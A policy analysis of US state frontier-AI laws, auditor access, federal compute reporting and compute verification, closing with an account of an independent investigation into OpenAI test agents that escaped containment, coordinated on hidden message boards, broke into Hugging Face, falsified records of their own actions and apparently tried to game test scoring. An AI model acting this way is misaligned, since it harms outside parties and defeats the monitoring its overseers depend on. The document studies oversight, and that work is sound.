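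If the developer and the auditor disagree about a file, the Act names nobody to decide the dispute and sets no deadline for handing the file over. The auditor cannot sue under the Act, because it creates no private right of action. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason not to press the developer too hard.

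### What the state receives

The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with section 10, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the audit's methods, and the nature of the information reviewed. The developer receives the report first and within 30 days must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy within that time to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act.

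Both can then request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Such a request seems to add little, since the officials already have a redacted copy, though they might use it to challenge redactions that went beyond the permitted grounds. However, "trade secrets" alone could cover much of what a regulator would want to read, including the compute used for each model.

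The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what it redacted. It must also keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model remains deployed and for five years afterwards, so the full version should still exist if the Attorney General later brings a case.

The Act's freedom of information exemption suggests that the state will sometimes hold more than the redacted version. It covers any unredacted audit report "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General", and any of the auditor's working papers that reach them. A developer might volunteer these documents, or the Attorney General might obtain them in a lawsuit. An employee might also pass on what they contain, since the Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger. The exemption does not give officials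 the power to demand the documents.

A private firm paid by the developer can therefore read material that the developer may withhold from the state. The European Commission can obtain business secrets but must protect them. Foreign spies might find a state agency easier to penetrate than a locked room at the developer's office. That risk is a reason to be careful with model weights or detailed security plans, but a weaker reason to withhold a finding that the company skipped its own safety tests. Since the exemption already prevents the public from obtaining the full report, the legislature could have let the Attorney General read it on the developer's premises under the same restrictions as the auditor.

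### Can a developer be fined for refusing the auditor?

Section 25 of the Act lists the failures for which a large developer can be fined:

- failing to publish or send a compliant document that the Act requires;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework;
- failing to have a third party perform an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)";
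- failing to report a critical safety incident; and
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The list does not include denying the auditor access. It is therefore unclear whether a developer has failed to have an audit if it hires a qualified auditor, refuses to show it the logs of one training run, and receives a report based on everything else.

On a narrow reading, a developer that denies its auditor access has not committed a punishable failure, because section 25 demands only that a third party perform an independent audit. The legislature listed the punishable failures one by one and could easily have included the denial of access. Courts are often reluctant to extend a penalty clause to conduct it does not name. On this reading, the access clause would bind the developer, but section 25 would impose no penalty for breaking it.

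On a broad reading, the words "as required by subsection (d)" cover the whole subsection, including the auditor's right to materials. An audit would therefore not satisfy subsection (d) if the developer withheld necessary files. This reading gives the access clause some force, and a developer could not meet its duty by hiring an auditor and showing it almost nothing.

The broad reading seems better when the refusal is so extensive that the auditor cannot reach a conclusion. A court would probably find that reading less persuasive if the auditor completed the report without one disputed file. The Attorney General would also have to show that the missing material was reasonably necessary, possibly without having seen it. Neither reading requires proof of harm.

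The Attorney General might have other grounds for a fine. If the missing files left the auditor unable to assess the company's internal controls, the published report would lack an assessment the Act requires, and the developer might have failed to publish a compliant document. If the developer's framework promised auditors full access, refusing it would breach the framework, and section 25 does penalise such a breach.

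A refusal could become public even without a fine. The right to materials is part of section 10, and the auditor must describe material deviations from that section. A serious refusal therefore belongs in the report, which the developer must publish. The developer could redact the details of a withheld file, but would struggle to claim that the refusal itself was a trade secret. Customers, insurers and investors could then take the refusal into account.

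The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. By comparison, a company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million for ignoring a request from the European Commission. The maximum first fine in Illinois is less than twice the $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the upper cost of their lightest kind of audit. Section 25 also doesn't provide for an order to open the files, so a developer that lost in court could pay the fine and still keep them closed.

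### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and their reporting rules define it in the same way. An event qualifies if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury; or
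- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

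These definitions leave out many events that a regulator would want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would have to report the theft under the first heading only if someone was hurt. If a model broke into another company's systems and caused $10 million in damage, the incident would not fall under the second. Goyal and colleagues blamed these narrow definitions for the absence of a mandatory report on the Hugging Face breach.

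Deception is the only one of the four that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm. The developer need not report deception that happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this exception would not necessarily cover a model that deceived its developer during a test of its hacking skills. An agency could dispute a developer's decision not to report such an event only if it learnt of the event another way.

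The whistleblower section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a second, slightly wider definition of an incident. It includes theft of model weights that results only in property damage or loss, and it covers general-purpose models below the compute threshold. This extends protection to more employees, because the section protects those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not expand what the company must report.

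In an incident report, a developer need only give the date, explain why the event qualifies and provide "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers.

### Whether California or New York can ask for more

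California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the model for much of the Illinois Act. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last duty matters because some internal models are never released to the public. However, the state receives only summaries, normally every quarter, and the developer can set another reasonable schedule. In Illinois and New York, the agency has a say in the schedule.

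In an analysis of the bill, the California Legislature called its approach "very light-touch". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits and has no provision letting an agency ask a developer for additional records.

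Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology is to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the aim of letting outsiders verify which models are covered. Outsiders can hardly verify a threshold of 10^26 operations without access to compute records. The Department can recommend a better definition to the legislature, but the law does not entitle it to those records.

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have let the state's Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol of each developer it covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements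 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026. The changes brought the law closer to California's and made an office in the Department of Financial Services responsible for it.

The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, contains no right to the unredacted document, but it allows the new office to adopt regulations. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would promote safety and transparency. The bill's examples include providing further information after an incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. The power to consider requirements probably includes the power to impose them, since an agency hardly needs statutory permission just to consider them, though a developer might argue otherwise.

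If the office does have this power, New York can ask for more than California can, but only through general rules. A regulation could require every large developer to submit a detailed account within 30 days of an incident, but it would be a poor way to request a particular log file from one company. The fines for failing to transmit a required document would probably apply to documents required by regulation, because the Act covers everything a developer must transmit "under this article".

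| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Ways for the agency to get more | Request the audit report, with redactions; add questions to the disclosure statement | None in SB 53 | Adopt new reporting rules; add questions to the disclosure statement |
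| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Every large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois or New York. Developers must renew it every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, or sooner if the information changes materially. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and must contain "all the information required" by the agency. That wording leaves open whether the agency could add a question about the compute used to train each model.

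The wording is broad enough to allow it, and neither law requires the agency to give a reason for each item. A developer could reply that the phrase covers only administrative details like those on the list, and that legislators would not have used a registration form to grant a general power to investigate. That argument seems stronger against a demand for test logs than against a request for a single compute figure, which would help the agency confirm that the company had to register at all.

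An agency that won this argument would have an unusually simple way to penalize companies that don't file. After notice and a hearing, it can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file the statement as required or to correct false information. It does not have to prove harm or go to court first. But not filing for a full year would cost a company only $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

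Each company must also name a contact person to receive inquiries about the law from government bodies, but the law does not require anyone to answer them.

All three laws leave existing legal powers intact, so an attorney general may be able to demand documents under a more general investigative statute. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Illinois will accept compliance with a designated federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. These provisions could matter if Congress adopted a measure such as the draft Great American AI Act.

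### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria. The bill's text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The applicant may charge these companies market rates, but the fee must not depend on what the auditor finds.

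SB 813 does not give designated auditors a right to any records. It also states that developers do not have to engage a designated auditor or undergo an audit to operate in California. In a press release, the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary.

Developers have one reason to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer expecting lawsuits might therefore want a good audit on file, and might not want the auditor to report that it refused to provide important records. This gives the auditor some bargaining power, but much less than a right to the records would, because the developer can always decide not to commission the audit.

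AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct more directly. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry by January 2029. From then on, anyone must register before offering or carrying out a covered AI audit. SB 813 defines these audits as assessments of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would likely impair its independence. It must give the company a report with a signed statement that it followed the law's requirements. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The digest does not list a duty for the company to give the auditor access to its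 records.

The state can thus punish an auditor for a careless or biased audit, but neither bill punishes a developer for withholding evidence from a careful auditor. Under SB 813, the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an auditor's designation must take account of any failure to keep adequate documentation. This could put a designated firm in a difficult position if it also audits a developer under the Illinois Act, because the developer may restrict the notes and copies that the firm takes away. The firm would do well to agree, before it starts work, on what it can keep, because it has little leverage once the contract is signed and the annual audit deadline is approaching.

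## The United States compute reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

None of the three state laws clearly gives an agency the right to obtain a developer's compute records. The federal government claimed such a right in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The Commerce Department sent AI companies a compulsory survey and then proposed requiring regular reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal took effect.

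### The order and the survey

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that excel, or could easily be modified to excel, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

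Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected their training and the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster (a group of connected chips that can work on one task) had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models.

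A president needs a statute to impose duties like these on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry in support of national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Congress clarified in 2003 that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, according to the Federal Register notice (2015) in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rules for its industry surveys.

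Because those rules already existed, the Bureau could question AI companies before it had written a rule about AI. It sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Bureau's later proposal in the Federal Register (2024) refers to companies that had completed the survey, so some evidently reported, but it doesn't give their names or number.

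### The duty to answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey rules in *15 CFR Part 702* give companies few ways to avoid answering. A company can request an exemption if replying would be impractical or take too much time, but the request does not pause the deadline. Extensions are generally for no more than two weeks. A confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier does not exempt a company from answering, so a cloud provider could not withhold its records of a developer's computing by citing their contract.

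A reply also counts as non-compliant if it gives only aggregate information when the Bureau asked for specifics. This is particularly useful for compute records, because a developer could not reply with a yearly total if asked how many operations it used in each training run.

If a company does not comply, the Bureau can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to answer, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Anyone who wilfully fails to answer also commits a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the failure to answer hid a danger or caused harm. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison might influence its executives. The penalty section of the Illinois Act, by contrast, does not provide for court orders to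 hand over files.

The Defense Production Act allows the government to demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to administer the Act. This relevance test is looser than the EU's "necessary" or Illinois's "reasonably necessary". The survey rules narrow it a little. Before sending a survey, the Bureau must establish the survey's scope and purpose, check that they fall within the Act, and confirm that it does not already have adequate data from an authoritative source. Only the government can use these powers, so they do not help independent auditors.

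### The proposed quarterly reports

A single survey soon goes out of date, so in September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent schedule. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, each company would notify the Bureau if it planned any training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order and on any other matter related to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an answer the Bureau found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that had notified the Bureau but had no further activity above the thresholds would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

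The proposal changed some of the order's interim thresholds:

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
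| Network between its machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of its machines | A single data centre | Not specified |

The network speed matters because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. The higher figure would have excluded some slower clusters, but without the single-site condition, the definition might have covered fast clusters spread over several buildings.

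The proposal had no obvious penalty for failing to send the initial notification. The survey rules punish a wilful failure to answer a survey or "other request for information", which would cover the Bureau's follow-up questions, but a company that never sent the notification would not have received any. The proposal did not amend the penalty clause, so prosecutors would have had to argue that the Act itself made the failure to notify a crime.

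### Objections to the rule

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, called on the Bureau to withdraw the proposal, which it considered an abuse of the Act, a Korean War-era law. Attorneys general from 20 states had already objected to the order itself in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Fox News reported. According to the Utah Attorney General, who led the coalition of states, they argued that the Act lets the president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology.

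The Act's age is a weak objection, since Congress clarified the survey power as recently as 2003. When a member of the public called the Act outdated in 2015, the Bureau replied that this was for Congress to decide. The objection about supervision is more serious, but it applies better to a licensing scheme than to a questionnaire. A company that answered every question could still have trained any model it liked, because the proposal gave the Bureau no power to stop a training run.

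The need to link every question to national defence was a more practical limit. The Bureau argued that the armed forces would depend on products containing these models, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. These reasons justify asking for the results of tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking. They would be much less convincing for a question about how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers, which is also a safety matter. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, used the same limit to argue for a narrower survey in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), asking the Bureau to demand only records closely tied to national defence.

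Industry groups also thought that the Bureau had underestimated the work. The Bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and the thresholds to cover at most 15 companies, which gives an average of at least 333 hours per company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) mistakenly treats 333 hours as the maximum, but if the thresholds covered only five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. The Chamber said that each report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model testing, business forecasting and legal teams.

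Even 3,330 hours, ten times the disputed average, would occupy fewer than two full-time employees, a small cost for a company that can train a model at this scale. The complaint about repetition has more merit. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from another trade body, proposed that a company should only have to confirm that a cluster it had already reported was still running. It also proposed reporting once or twice a year and allowing 60 days to answer follow-up questions.

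Annual reports would miss too much, because a developer with enough chips can complete a large training run in a month or two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, supported quarterly reports and wanted the interval to depend on how long large runs typically take. MIRI (2024) also proposed that companies report unplanned runs promptly, perhaps within one business week. Otherwise, a company might start a risky run just after filing a report. If prompt reports of unplanned runs had been required, the Bureau could probably have accepted less frequent routine reports without losing much.

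Both supporters and opponents of the rule worried that the reported information could be stolen. A spy could have learned from it where the largest clusters were, how companies protected their models and which models had dangerous abilities. Yet the Bureau planned to receive notifications by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the sender emails the password separately and an intruder can read the inbox. It preferred a secure portal and isolated storage. MIRI suggested three levels of secrecy, with the most valuable technical insights, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details at the top. Under its proposal, selected agencies could have seen the results of tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or weapons development.

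The rules already treated all survey answers as confidential, and anyone who wilfully disclosed them faced the same maximum penalty as a company that refused to answer. Industry groups still wanted an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. A better submission system and a sentence on that exemption would have met most of these concerns, so the concerns were reasons to revise the proposal rather than abandon it.

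### The end of the proposal

The Institute for Law & AI inferred from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely, but noted that the next administration could scrap the rule. Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 of 2026 expands government oversight of advanced models, but on a voluntary basis.

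The reporting duty would have been in section 702.7 of the Bureau's regulations. eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition, shows that this part of the regulations still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026. No company therefore had to file the proposed quarterly reports, and the January 2024 survey is the only compulsory reporting that the Bureau described.

The general survey rules outlasted the order, so the department could send AI companies another compulsory survey without a new statute or rule, as long as Congress keeps the underlying powers in force. The proposed rule would have made such surveys routine, but even a final rule would have depended on an administration that wanted to enforce it.

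### Calculating a compute figure

Companies can apply a compute threshold consistently only if they count operations the same way. SIIA and CCIA therefore asked the Bureau to follow the method proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under the proposed rule, multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

The rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter for every token, counting multiplication and addition separately. The model first uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations.

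Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should count only these "active" parameters. For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, it gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

The result is just below 10^26. If the developer then uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26.

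The developer would have had to report this model under the executive order, whose threshold applied to all the compute used to train a model. The proposed rule was less clear because its threshold applied to a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer could have argued that the original training and the reinforcement learning were separate runs, each below the threshold. The Bureau could have replied that its definition expressly included fine-tuning and that "any process" could have several stages. CCIA had warned that the definition was unclear. The Illinois Act avoids the problem by adding later training to the original total.

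### Checking the figure against the hardware

An inspector can calculate compute from the chips, whereas the developer calculates it from the model. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice (its utilisation), it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. At that rate, 1.06 × 10^26 operations take about 74 million chip-hours, or roughly a month on 100,000 chips.

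If the data centre's logs also record about 74 million chip-hours, the two accounts agree. If they record 95 million, 21 million chip-hours are unexplained, enough for about 3 × 10^25 further operations. The developer might have trained something it did not declare. Other possible explanations are that the chips repeated operations to save memory, part of the run failed, or utilisation was 31% instead of 40%. The inspector should ask for measured utilisation, because a company that can choose the percentage can make almost any two figures match.

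A cluster of 100,000 of these chips has a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, exactly the proposal's threshold for clusters. At 40% utilisation, it would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for training runs. A cluster half that size could do the same work in 58 days, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The Bureau might then have learnt of the run only from the developer.

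The proposed rule also left cluster speeds open to interpretation because it did not specify the numerical precision. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so the owners of two identical clusters could have reported different maximum speeds. The rule did exclude the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping calculations that involve zeros.

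An inspector learns less from comparing two figures if the same company supplied both. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, proposed collecting information from more parties. Its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), recommended a national registry of large clusters of advanced chips. Chip-makers would report large sales, data centres would report the chips they held, and developers would report the hardware they used for each training run. The Bureau could then look for clusters that appeared in the sales records but that no data centre or developer had reported.

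Chaudhry also wanted the government to develop standards for security features built into the chips, which could confirm a chip's location and perhaps how its owner had used it. Chip registration seems much easier to introduce but would show only that a cluster existed.

MIRI proposed collecting each cluster's electricity use, which could help an inspector judge whether its chips had been busy or idle. It also wanted cloud providers to identify customers who bought significant amounts of compute below the reporting threshold, because a developer might split a large project among several accounts. Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers and reports on their large training runs, but an American developer using an American cloud could have avoided those checks.

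### What compute records can show

Compute records can show that a developer's account of its activities is incomplete. In a quarter, 100,000 chips provide about 219 million chip-hours. If the developer attributes 149 million of them to declared training, experiments and customers, the remaining 70 million would be enough to train another model just above the 10^26 threshold at the same utilisation. The chips may have been idle during those hours, but the regulator can ask the developer to account for them.

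The records can also show when a company starts using its own models more heavily. MIRI wanted each cluster's owner to report how much of the cluster's work was training and how much was inference, which means running a trained model. If inference rises sharply while customer traffic stays flat, the company's staff or software may be using a model that the public has not seen. A regulator would have to ask for internal and customer use separately, because both would count as inference under MIRI's proposal.

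Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference uncertain, because the model generates large numbers of answers during training. A developer that counted this work as inference could report much less training compute. The Bureau's definition of training as "any process" of learning from data probably covered this work, but an explicit rule would have been safer.

A complete and accurate compute record doesn't show whether a model is safe. A developer can use the same number of operations to train a model with careful safeguards or with none. Stealing a model's weights requires no training compute, so a record of training compute wouldn't show the theft. The chip-hours spent on a hacking test after training look much the same whether the agents stay in the test environment or break into Hugging Face.

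Training compute is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. MIRI supported the thresholds but acknowledged several weaknesses. Without adding much to the training total, a developer can improve a model in one dangerous field with a little fine-tuning, give it better tools, or let it use more computing power for each answer.

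Training methods also improve. According to MIRI, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held, a developer in October 2026 could match a model that had required 10^26 operations in October 2023 with only about 4.4 × 10^24, less than a twentieth of the original threshold and less than half the EU's. A fixed threshold would miss such a model, although it might still identify the companies then training the largest models.

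MIRI proposed keeping training compute as the best available measure and updating the threshold regularly. This seems reasonable if the threshold only determines who has to answer questions. A mistake would then give a harmless developer some paperwork or leave a dangerous one unquestioned for a time. A regulator that can also demand records from companies below the threshold can limit the second kind of mistake. A threshold would be a much worse basis for deciding which models to ban.

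The Bureau would have depended on its red-teaming questions to judge how dangerous a particular model was. Chaudhry wanted companies to submit the raw data and unusual results, along with anonymised details of the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest. An average can hide the most important results. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in 98 of 100 attempts, its average looks good, but the Bureau would want to read the other two answers. SIIA cautioned that testing for dangerous capabilities was still a young science and that the Bureau would have to keep revising its questions. That is also a good reason to collect the raw data, because officials can re-examine it when the tests improve.

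## Access by agreement: the investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The first outside account of how the agents behaved came from three researchers who had access by agreement with OpenAI, rather than from a regulator or an auditor with statutory rights.

Two of the three researchers worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR and Redwood Research published their findings and the conditions of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven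 agreed questions. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The report confirms all of these terms, but some look different in context.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. It reached an agreement with the researchers on 29 July, and they started work at its offices that evening. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days.

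The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

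OpenAI also chose the period the researchers examined, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers did not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The investigators could not query an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that no outsider could test whether the model would do the same thing again.

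OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, although the researchers' private report contained more than a hundred. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, and figures for the budgets that determined how long agents could run. A notice on the first page states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. This lets readers judge roughly how much the redactions matter without seeing what was redacted.

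METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the total cost of their lightest kind of audit.

### How the researchers discovered that records were missing

The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. They asked for more, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts and the contents of the main message board the agents had used to communicate.

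The researchers used the message board to check how complete their collection of transcripts was. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the collection covered about 30% of the agents' activity. Like comparing a developer's declared training with a data centre's logs, this check compares two records of the same activity.

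The researchers had already asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI at first decided to proceed with the existing material because assembling the rest would have taken much longer. After the sampling exercise, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample, the researchers could probably match 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the larger collection.

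The additional records changed the findings. The researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications, all small and apparently experimental. OpenAI had no duty to invite the researchers back, and if it had not, the published account would have missed the falsifications.

### What the investigation established

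About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. In their written reasoning, agents often described the attack as outside their assigned task, but this very rarely stopped them. The researchers found no attempt by the agents to alert a human.

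METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. In its own report, OpenAI gives more weight to the possibility that Hugging Face held solutions to the test. The difference affects prevention, because a developer worried about agents gaming the scoring would examine how its tests and training reward them, as well as guarding the answers. The public would probably not have known about METR's interpretation if OpenAI had been the only source.

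The researchers were less sure about several other points. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read more than a thousand of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand.

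They also could not be certain that the message board was intact, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

A legal right to the records would not have solved either problem. The researchers needed computing power as well as permission to use the transcripts, and OpenAI raised their text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

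### The questions that stayed with OpenAI

A regulator would probably want to know what OpenAI knew before the breach and why it did not act sooner. The agreement did not cover these questions, so the public has had to rely on OpenAI's own report.

According to that report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software repository. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the breach began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the episode as a series of missed warnings, and OpenAI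 concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI says it brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser. An outsider cannot tell whether the list of warnings is complete.

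Access by agreement also gives investigators a reason to soften their reports. METR acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a statutory right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but one whom the developer hires every year, as in Illinois, would still have some.

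The investigation was also much narrower than the kind METR recommends. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and test whether the planned remedies address those causes, which could take weeks or months.

### Why California received no mandatory report

No public account of the breach mentions deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in California's SB 53.

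The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that points to a greater catastrophic risk, is less clear. Agents that falsify transcripts come fairly close. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small trials aimed at an automated scorer, that the agents rarely seemed intent on hiding from people, and that none of this made a catastrophe materially more likely. That reply is probably good enough, but it depends on details that the researchers established only in August. California had no way to request those details, and the developer makes the initial decision about whether an event qualifies.

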